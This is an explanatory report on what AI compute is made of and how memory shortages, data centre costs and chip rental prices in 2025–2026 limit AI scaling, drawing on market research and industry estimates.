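# Compute prices and physical bottlenecks as limits on AI scaling

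## What is AI compute made of, and how can it become scarce?

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by passing very large amounts of data through it. Inference, which means running the trained model, produces its answers. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for that arithmetic. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Because chips differ a lot in computing power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022.

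AI has improved partly because developers have used more of this hardware. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI chips* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Factories, buildings and power supplies have to keep up with that growth, and they have not always done so. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

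### From silicon wafer to running server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designs an accelerator, which takes a year or longer for an advanced chip, and sends the design files to a factory, nearly always one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The factory makes the chips on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask and etch away material along the pattern. They repeat this over hundreds of steps to form the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The wafer is then cut into rectangular processor dies, which are tested to remove defective ones.

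The processor die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies it with data at very high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and connecting them vertically through the silicon. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one chip. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before.

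Each of these parts can become a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits total output even when the other inputs are plentiful. The usual version of the H100 has five working HBM stacks, so five million stacks are enough for only a million H100s, however many processor dies TSMC has ready. The scarcest part has changed from year to year.

Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips from four US designers in the last quarter of 2025, packaging 15%, the processor die 13% and everything else about 10%. Memory's share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every cost were at the extreme of its estimated range. The four designers' components cost about $52 billion in 2025, roughly a quarter of what buyers spent that year on a somewhat wider set of AI chips. Much of the gap between component costs and chip prices is the designers' profit margin.

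Finished accelerators go into servers along with ordinary processors (CPUs) and networking parts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 GPUs in one rack a little over two metres tall. A rack in a non-AI data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts, while the processors in this one draw more than 100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips, and cooling equipment outside the building releases the heat.

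One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.53, computing equipment outside the servers by another 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by about 1.4 at peak. Epoch AI multiplies these factors to get 2.44, using Nvidia's reference designs, so real sites will differ. A million such chips would need about 2.4 gigawatts, more than twice Seattle's average electricity use. The power comes from the grid through substations and transformers, from on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators as backup.

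### What each kind of memory does

Data centres use several kinds of memory and storage because fast memory is expensive. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), one of the fastest kinds, holds the model's parameters and the data in use while the accelerator computes. Each generation of chips carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, up from 141 on the earlier H200.

Conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, sits on modules near the server's CPUs. It holds data on the way to and from the accelerators, and loses that data when the power goes off. An AI server has roughly eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional server, according to Fortune (2026).

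NAND flash keeps its contents without power. In solid-state drives, it stores copies of models, the saved states of long training runs and data that servers need to read quickly. Hard disks store data on spinning magnetic platters. They are slow but cheap per byte, so they suit very large collections such as raw training data, logs and backups.

### Where the money goes

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers made up 60% of the total cost of ownership, which spreads the up-front cost over the years of use and adds the running costs.

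To spread a purchase, Epoch AI multiplies it by a capital recovery factor. In the standard formula this is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the yearly cost of capital and n the number of years the equipment lasts. Servers and networking wear out or go out of date quickly and get a factor of 0.24. The building and its fittings last longer and get 0.13. The yearly total comes to $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the gigawatt. These figures together are enough to work out roughly how the money divides:

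| Part of the data centre | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | about $21 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Networking | about $3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Building, cooling, electrical equipment and land | about $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Running costs | – | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion |

At Epoch AI's assumed price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, and with the equipment drawing 71% of its capacity on average, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or only 7% of the total. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost by 7%, while doubling server prices would raise it by 60%. So a shortage of power can hold a project back long before high electricity prices do.

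The estimated yearly cost depends heavily on how long the computing equipment stays useful, falling from about $13 billion if it lasts three years to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The estimate is for a hypothetical site with US average costs, a full grid connection and GB200 servers, and some of its inputs, such as electricity and land prices, date from 2024.

Here, "a gigawatt" means the capacity of the computing equipment alone, and the whole site needs more power. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the same kind of building costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

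The $14 billion or so outside computing and networking is spread across many items. In a separate breakdown reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the broker Bernstein puts generators and turbines at about 6% of the budget, transformers at 5%, backup power units at 4%, cooling at 4% and storage at 1 to 1.5%. A transformer costs little compared with the servers, but it can delay the whole site if it arrives late.

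### Contract, spot and rental prices

Buyers pay for hardware in different ways, and the prices can diverge. A contract price is what a maker and a large buyer agree on for a quarter or longer. A spot price is what someone pays for immediate delivery. A rental price is what a customer pays to use one AI chip for one hour, while someone else owns the chip and the building that houses it.

Memory contracts used to fix prices for six to twelve months. Even if spot prices jumped, renegotiation usually moved the contract price by only about 10%, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppliers have since moved towards terms of a quarter or even a month. Some also use post-settlement pricing, where the buyer takes delivery at an agreed price and the two sides adjust the final payment to the market price at the end. However, TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that long-term supply agreements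 are becoming more common among large buyers. The two trends can coexist because a long agreement can guarantee a quantity and let the price change with the market.

Spot prices react faster than contract prices, but they often reflect very little trade. In November 2025 the market researcher TrendForce reported that the spot price of a common memory chip rose 7.1% in one week, from $11.07 to $11.86, while sellers held back stock and few chips changed hands. In March 2026 TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026) showed contract prices for PC memory rising sharply while weak retail sales pulled spot prices down. A falling spot price is therefore weak evidence that large buyers are paying less.

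A rental price has to cover the owner's costs over time. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* calculates the hourly cost of a GPU from the price of the server, its power use, the charges for space and electricity, and the cost of capital. At 1,000 to 1,200 watts per accelerator, plus server and networking overheads, the one-gigawatt site would hold roughly 480,000 to 570,000 accelerators. Its annual cost of $8.5 billion comes to about $1.70 to $2.00 per accelerator per hour, if none ever stands idle and the owner earns only its cost of capital. The market price can be well above or below that, because it depends on current demand for chips, while the owner's cost depends mostly on what it paid for them earlier.

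### Why a shortage raises prices first

When demand for a component jumps and factories are already running at full capacity, extra orders draw down stocks and then push up the price until some buyers order less or give up. Contracts keep prices from rising freely for months at a time, and manufacturers favor the customers they most want to keep, so eventually they start to ration supplies instead of selling to anyone willing to pay.

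Memory went through both stages in late 2025. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025) reported that as contract prices surged, suppliers prioritized server customers and kept PC makers' allocations flat or reduced them. By the end of December, some suppliers had stopped supplying certain clients, who had to buy memory modules at higher prices instead, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025).

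A leading-edge memory factory takes three to five years to go from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*. Because memory has no substitute, many buyers would rather pay more than delay a product.

Prices can rise sharply when demand grows and supply doesn't. Suppose a 1% rise in price cuts the amount of compute people buy by only 0.2%, and demand grows by 20% while supply stays fixed. The price then has to rise by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5, before the amount wanted falls back to the amount available. If a 1% rise in price instead cut purchases by 1%, a price rise of 20% would be enough.

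The same arithmetic can also make prices fall sharply. High prices lead several makers to build factories at once, and those factories open years later, at about the same time. If supply ends up 40% above its starting level while demand is still only 20% above, the price falls to about 46% of its starting level. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* warns of such a collapse if AI demand falls short when the new capacity opens.

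Cheaper production used to soften these price swings, because each generation of memory stored more for the same money. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis argues that density gains have slowed, so DRAM prices now depend more on how much production capacity makers add and when. When prices rose steeply in 2026, cheaper production was doing less to limit the increase.

### How spending turns into compute

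Prices affect AI development through a simple identity. Price-performance is the computing power a dollar buys, so the compute bought in any period equals spending times price-performance. It follows that:

growth factor of compute bought = growth factor of spending × growth factor of price-performance

If spending doubles and price-performance rises 1.5 times, compute triples. If price-performance stays flat, compute only doubles.

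Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip purchases, in constant 2025 dollars, add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a 1.63-fold increase. Price-performance improved 1.91 times between the two years as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The computing power bought therefore grew about 3.1 times, and more than half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from better price-performance. Such gains come in bursts, and from 2023 to mid-2024 price-performance improved only about 6% a year.

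The estimates use peak performance from specification sheets and, for most chips, one price for the whole period. They count chips sold, which may not yet be running. They also leave out the rest of the server, so a rise in the price of conventional DRAM would not affect them. To apply the identity to whole data centres, price-performance has to include their full cost.

When supply is tight, higher spending can lower price-performance. If AI companies double their spending but makers can deliver only 1.5 times as much computing power, price-performance falls to 0.75 of its old level, and half of the extra money goes to sellers through higher prices.

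## Why did memory and storage prices rise so sharply?

In the third quarter of 2026, buyers spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM as a year earlier but got only about 4% more of it, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (November 2026). These figures imply that the average price per gigabyte rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. Some of the increase reflects a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory, but most of it is higher prices for the same kinds.

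### The price record

Most DRAM contract prices were rising again by the second quarter of 2025, when industry revenue reached $31.6 billion, according to TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%* (2025). Revenue rose to $41.4 billion in the third quarter, and by November DRAM makers had almost no stock left, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025).

The table gives TrendForce's figures from then on. Price changes are for contract prices compared with the previous quarter.

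| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash | DRAM industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% (outcome) | +33–38% (estimate) | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% (outcome) | +55–60% (forecast) | $97.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | +70–75% (forecast) | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (forecast) | +10–15% (forecast) | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | +15–20% (forecast) | – |

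Conventional DRAM contract prices rose 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, which covers TrendForce's review of the quarter. They rose another 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). These two outcomes are the firmest numbers here, and together they mean that contract prices roughly tripled in two quarters (2.8 to 3.0 times). If the later forecasts were right, conventional DRAM in the last quarter of 2026 costs 5.5 to 6.6 times what it did in the third quarter of 2025, and NAND flash 4.4 to 5.3 times.

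Price rises in the second and third quarters of 2026 are less certain. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) gave rises of about 80% and 40% for DRAM, far above TrendForce's forecasts. Micron's accounts support TrendForce's lower figure for the second quarter. Its average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the low 60s in the quarter to late May, according to S&P Global (2026), while its NAND price rose by around 80%.

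Industry revenue also suggests that 80% is too high as an average for the rise in conventional DRAM prices in the second quarter of 2026, though some customers may well have paid it. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* (2026) reports that shipments grew only modestly that quarter, so the average price of all DRAM rose by somewhat less than 60%. Conventional DRAM prices could have risen faster if HBM prices stayed flat, but for them to rise 80%, HBM would have had to make up about 30% of all DRAM revenue in the first quarter, or nearly $30 billion. That seems too much for one quarter, since Epoch AI estimates that the four US chip designers spent about $52 billion on all AI chip components in the whole of 2025.

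TrendForce's forecast for the third quarter may have been a little low. In July, *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that suppliers were signalling increases of around 30%. SK hynix's average DRAM price then rose by a percentage in the high 20s (Hardwareluxx, *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden*, 2026), the strongest price growth among the three big makers (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). Total DRAM revenue rose 24.5%, so the average price of all DRAM probably rose by about 20%, and a 40% rise is hard to believe.

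TrendForce's forecasts were much too low while prices were accelerating. It first forecast a rise of 8–13% for the fourth quarter of 2025 and raised this to 18–23% in late October, as Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reported, but the actual rise was more than twice that. For the first quarter of 2026, Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* gave TrendForce's forecast as 55–60%, and TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised it to 90–95% on 2 February. In January, TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) had projected a rise of more than 70% for the whole of 2026, which the first quarter alone exceeded.

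Storage prices rose more slowly than DRAM prices at first, then caught up. The main cause was demand for enterprise drives, the solid-state drives used in data centres. TrendForce forecast that their prices would rise 53–58% in the first quarter of 2026, a record at the time. For the fourth quarter, they were the only memory product whose price TrendForce expected to rise faster than in the previous quarter, according to udn's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026). TrendForce expected demand for them, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% over the year. The market for PC drives was much weaker because PC makers had built up stocks in the first half and were fitting smaller drives to save money.

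### How AI demand spread through the memory market

HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory because of the extra stacking and bonding, according to a Micron executive cited in Rojas (2026), *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*.

If a maker of conventional DRAM moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM, its output of conventional DRAM falls by 20%. Those wafers produce only a third as many gigabytes of HBM, so its total output falls by about 13%. If every maker did the same, and each 1% price rise cut purchases by only 0.2%, the price of conventional DRAM would triple.

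Demand for conventional DRAM was also growing. While a model generates an answer, the system stores intermediate results for all the text so far, known as the KV cache, and reads them back for each new word or fragment. Long conversations and documents make this cache large. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also run partly on ordinary server processors. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that data centres were shifting their priority from AI servers to general-purpose servers as inference grew. Those servers need a lot of conventional DRAM, which was already scarce because HBM production was using the wafers.

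Relative prices suggest that demand for ordinary server memory became at least as important as demand for HBM. HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM, used to cost four to five times as much per gigabyte as server DDR5, the current standard type of conventional DRAM. In January 2026 TrendForce expected it to cost only one to two times as much by the end of the year. Because HBM takes three times the wafer capacity per gigabyte, it has to sell for roughly three times the price to bring in the same revenue per wafer, so DDR5 was becoming more attractive to produce. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) had predicted this in October 2025, and by January some makers were moving capacity back to DDR5.

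Only a few companies could respond to the extra demand. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The next largest, the Chinese maker CXMT, had 9.5% in the second quarter, and its revenue had doubled in three months, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Smaller Taiwanese makers took orders for older types of memory that the big three were abandoning.

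The shortage then spread from one product to another because many kinds of memory share production lines. In early 2026, makers converted some NAND lines to more profitable DRAM, which limited the supply of storage. Graphics memory became scarce because it uses similar production processes to DDR5. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reported that by July a lack of DRAM was limiting the supply of some enterprise drives.

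By the end of 2025, suppliers had almost no stock to soften the surge in demand, and in the second quarter of 2026 their stocks were at historic lows. Customers made the shortage worse by stockpiling. PC makers, for example, feared that servers would take all the capacity and bought more than they needed, which raised prices even though PC sales were weak.

Manufacturers could also do little to raise output quickly, since new factories take years to build. TrendForce expects most of the extra supply in 2026 and 2027 to come from newer manufacturing processes that get more memory from each wafer, with only modest growth in the number of wafers.

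### Buyers commit years ahead

Large customers responded by signing much longer contracts. In October 2026 SK hynix (2026) announced agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices under these agreements follow the market within an agreed range. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) mentions local reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also wanted contracts with Samsung and SK hynix, with some pushing for terms up to 2035. SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes demand still under discussion.

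NAND makers have done the same. They have already committed half of their 2027 capacity under long-term agreements, according to udn's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名* (2026), which covers TrendForce's research. The five largest listed NAND companies had over $86 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up 25% from the previous quarter.

Micron's customers have accepted much of the risk in their contracts, which run from 2026 to 2030 and require them to pay for agreed volumes whether or not they take them. Fortune (2026) reports that customers guaranteed the contracts with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. The contracts have a price floor and a ceiling set at roughly the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Even at the floor, Micron's management expects a higher gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) than in the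 company's best quarter of any earlier boom, when it was in the low 60s as a percentage.

However, prices could still fall a long way before they reached such a floor. Micron (2026) forecast a gross margin of about 86% for its fiscal fourth quarter. At that margin, $100 of memory costs $14 to make. If costs stayed the same, the price could drop to about $37 and still leave a margin of 62%. The floor may be somewhat higher, and the 86% covers all of Micron's products, but the contracts seem to allow prices to fall by more than half. The $22 billion of guarantees is also less than half the $50 billion in revenue that Micron expected for that quarter. Customers in serious trouble might still try to renegotiate.

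The price ceilings in some contracts are slowing the rise for now. TrendForce estimates that they cover nearly half of all purchases. It attributes the smaller increases in the fourth quarter of 2026 to the ceilings and to PC and phone makers nearing the limit of what they can afford. The ceilings don't increase the supply of memory, so buyers without such a contract have to bid against one another for what remains.

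### Did makers hold back supply on purpose?

SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which makes people suspect that makers are keeping memory scarce, and for particular products they are. TrendForce wrote in its March 2026 forecast, *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), that NAND makers aimed to hold up prices by continuing to limit the supply of drives for PCs. In July it gave "disciplined production cuts" by leading makers as one reason why prices of DRAM for consumer electronics would keep rising.

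The evidence is much weaker for memory as a whole. Stocks were at historic lows, so makers were not piling up finished chips to sell later. SK hynix plans to run its new M15X factory at full capacity by the end of 2026, and expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. Micron told investors in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) that shortages of DRAM and NAND were limiting demand for both AI and ordinary servers. Cuts in memory for PCs and televisions also fit with makers moving the same production lines to more profitable server products.

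However, one October 2026 report, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), quoted industry sources who expected supply from leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with SK hynix's forecast from the same week. The sources may have meant the memory left for smaller buyers after makers fill their large contracts.

Makers could also hold back by building too few factories, and the largest have a reason to do so even without an agreement. Suppose a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 0.2%. If a maker with 30% of the market raises its output by 1%, total supply grows by 0.3%, the price falls by about 1.5%, and the maker's revenue falls by about 0.5%. A maker with 10% of the market would gain about 0.5% in revenue from the same decision, because its rivals bear most of the loss from the lower price. That may help explain why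 CXMT has been gaining share.

SK hynix plans to increase investment significantly in 2027 but will adjust its scale and timing to customer demand and profitability. This caution is sensible for a company that has been through gluts, but it also keeps prices higher for longer. The shortage would probably have happened without such restraint, because demand grew much faster than manufacturers could add capacity. Restraint made the shortage worse for buyers of PCs and consumer electronics, and it could well determine how quickly supply catches up.

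### How this compares with earlier booms

The last comparable boom, from 2016 to 2018, came from demand for general servers and lasted about nine quarters, according to TrendForce. This one began in the third quarter of 2025, so a boom of the same length would run through the third quarter of 2027. The current boom has already been far more profitable for makers, as Micron's margins show. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. It also thinks long contracts could make the market less volatile.

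The price of a gigabyte of memory has fallen enormously over the decades, and earlier shortages only interrupted that decline. A sixfold price rise would undo about eight years of progress if the price had been falling by 20% a year, and about seventeen if it had been falling by 10%. SemiAnalysis argues that density gains have slowed, which makes the 10% case more relevant today. In that case, prices could fall sharply when the shortage ends and still stay well above their 2025 level for years.

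### When might prices fall?

Some memory prices had begun to fall by late November 2026. The spot price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, the generation before DDR5, dropped about 7% in three weeks to $43.32, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам'ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026), a Ukrainian report of TrendForce's data. In the last of those weeks, the price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose slightly to $60.83.

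Contract prices may not follow spot prices down soon. Rojas reports that the contract price of 8-gigabit DDR4 for PCs was $27.50 in October, after nineteen monthly increases in a row. The spot price was still more than one and a half times the contract price, so contract prices could keep rising while spot prices fall.

At an event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) also reports that Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year. Compounded, TrendForce's forecast increases would raise prices by 8–31% over 2027.

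TrendForce has also published two scenarios for the turn, which udn's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026) describes. In the base case, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall across the board from the first quarter of 2028. Makers keep adding supply in this scenario, while server shipments grow more slowly in 2028. TrendForce gives several possible reasons for the slowdown:

- US policy on data centres could tighten after the midterm elections, and power is already limited.
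- Nvidia might lend less to neoclouds, the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.
- New US export rules could reduce demand in Asia. Chinese cloud companies have already cut their forecasts for server memory, though North American ones took up most of what they gave up.

In the pessimistic case, prices turn down in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall further in 2028. Server makers cut their orders, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, neoclouds invest less or merge, and the US imposes stricter controls. The stocks matter a lot because stockpiling during the shortage pushed prices up. Customers with extra memory can stop buying for a while when they expect prices to drop, which would help to lower them.

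Others expect the shortage to last longer. SK hynix forecasts that demand will exceed supply through 2030, as AI investment spreads from a few large companies to ordinary businesses and governments. It benefits if customers believe this, but it is also spending heavily on new capacity. Deloitte, according to Rojas, expects no meaningful new factory capacity until 2029 or 2030. That seems too late, since SK hynix expects the first phase of its new Yongin site to enter full-scale operation in 2027, and TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July that new factories from all three big makers were coming online.

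The disagreement is therefore mostly about demand in 2028, which depends on how much cloud companies choose to spend and whether they can get the buildings and power to use the memory. TrendForce's record during the boom suggests its dates could be off by perhaps a year either way. Even if its forecasts for 2027 are right, conventional DRAM would end that year at roughly six to nine times its price in the third quarter of 2025, so AI companies would face at least another year of expensive memory before any relief in 2028.

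## Is AI computing itself getting more expensive?

Memory is the largest component cost of an AI chip, so the jump in memory prices should have made AI computing more expensive. Whether it did depends on whether a buyer purchases a new chip, rents one by the hour, or pays only for the answers of a model that runs on it. Rental prices rose steeply in 2026 and some list prices rose too, while the cost of getting an answer of a given quality kept falling by more than 90% a year.

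### What a dollar of new chips buys

From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the computing power that a dollar bought rose by about 49% a year, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year it doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined computing power of the AI chips sold by the money buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance of each chip × units sold) / sum of (price of each chip × units sold)

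Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, which makes chips with different number formats comparable.

This average can rise even when no chip gets cheaper, because buyers can switch to better ones. In the second quarter of 2024, 70% of spending went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200. By the last quarter of 2025, their share had dropped to 1%, and 79% went to the GB200 and GB300, both Blackwell chips. The average dollar bought about 2.4 times as much computing power at the end of those six quarters as at the start, while a dollar spent on an H100 bought only 12% more. The average was therefore flat and then jumped, which the fitted trend of 49% a year doesn't show. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year.

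In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

The method uses a single price for most chips, so it would miss a price rise on a chip already on sale. The series stops at the end of 2025, before most of the surge in memory prices, because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists no newer version among its releases from early November to 3 December.

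The same hardware seems to have become more expensive in 2026. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for workstations, cost about $8,565 when it launched in March 2025. Its US list price was $13,250 earlier in 2026 and later reached $16,000, according to The New Indian Express, an 87% rise from the launch price in about a year and a half. However, the card uses graphics memory instead of HBM, and large buyers of data centre chips negotiate their own prices, so the increases they faced may have been quite different.

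Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices in 2026 of $544,280 for a new server with eight B300 chips and $324,438 for one with eight H100s. Even refurbished H100 servers cost $246,000, or about $30,750 per chip. The B300 server costs 1.68 times as much as the new H100 server but has more than three times the peak computing power, so newer chips still provide more peak computing power per dollar.

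If sellers raised the price of comparable chips by 20% in a year, an underlying 49% improvement in price-performance would shrink to about 24%. Something like this seems most likely for 2026, with price-performance still improving but more slowly than before. Prices would have had to rise about 49% in the year to stop the improvement altogether.

Peak operations per second may also understate what newer chips can do. When a model generates text, its speed often depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. So for companies that mainly run agents, useful work per dollar probably improved faster than it did by the standard measure.

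### What the parts cost

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, while the processor die's share barely changed. The four US designers' component bill grew by about $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of that.

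The rise in memory's share is probably real, though its size is uncertain. If only the cost of memory varies within its estimated range, the share was 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. If all the component costs can vary to opposite extremes, the two ranges widen until they overlap. But the errors would have to be in opposite directions at the two dates for the share not to have risen, and most errors in a cost model would affect both dates similarly.

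Some of the increase came from designers fitting more memory to each chip, so the increase alone doesn't show that HBM became more expensive. Components make up only about a quarter of what buyers pay for chips, so HBM makes up about a sixth. If HBM prices doubled and designers passed on only the extra cost, chips would cost about 17% more. HBM prices would have to nearly quadruple within a year to cancel out a 49% gain in price-performance.

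But sellers sometimes raise prices by more than their costs have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that when DDR5 contract prices reached about five times their level of a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, server makers raised AI server prices by much more than their component costs had risen, to protect themselves against further increases. Some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return had become too low. The chips they would have bought never reached the rental market, and rents went up.

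### What an hour on a chip costs

The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 companies that rent out or use chips. Most of the industry had expected the price to fall, because the newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply.

The H100 stayed in demand for several reasons. It can still give the best value for some training work, and AI agents and image and video generators were using far more compute. AI labs also renewed the leases on their old clusters, so few H100s came back onto the market, and some customers paid the same hourly rate as two or three years earlier. By March it was nearly impossible to find spare H100s, H200s or B200s on a contract of any length.

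Other rental figures come from companies that build price indices. Ornn uses completed trades instead of list prices, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*. Silicon Data combines data from about 100 sources, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. Unlike Silicon Data, Ornn also brokers compute, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has invested in it, so Ornn and a16z both stand to gain from an active market.

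The Ornn prices in the table come from the venture capitalist Tunguz, FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) and Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. The Silicon Data prices come from udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026).

| Chip | Index | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
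| H100 | Silicon Data | just under $2 (January 2026) | nearly $3 (August 2026) |
| H200 | Ornn | $3.47–3.78 (mid-June 2026) | $6.53 (late November 2026) |
| B200 | Ornn | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) |
| B200 | Silicon Data | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (August 2026) |

The indices show rents rising, but by different amounts. For the B200, Ornn's price more than doubled in about six weeks, while Silicon Data's rose by 10–20% in seven months from a much higher starting point. Part of the difference is timing, because Ornn's prices had dipped before they rose. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that Ornn's prices for both the B200 and the H100 fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter.

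In the same months, SemiAnalysis found that H100 contract prices were rising. Contracts make up most of the rental business by value, so its survey is probably the better guide to what large customers were paying that quarter. In July, the index provider CF Benchmarks (2026) wrote that there was no widely established, single, transparent reference price for renting an H100.

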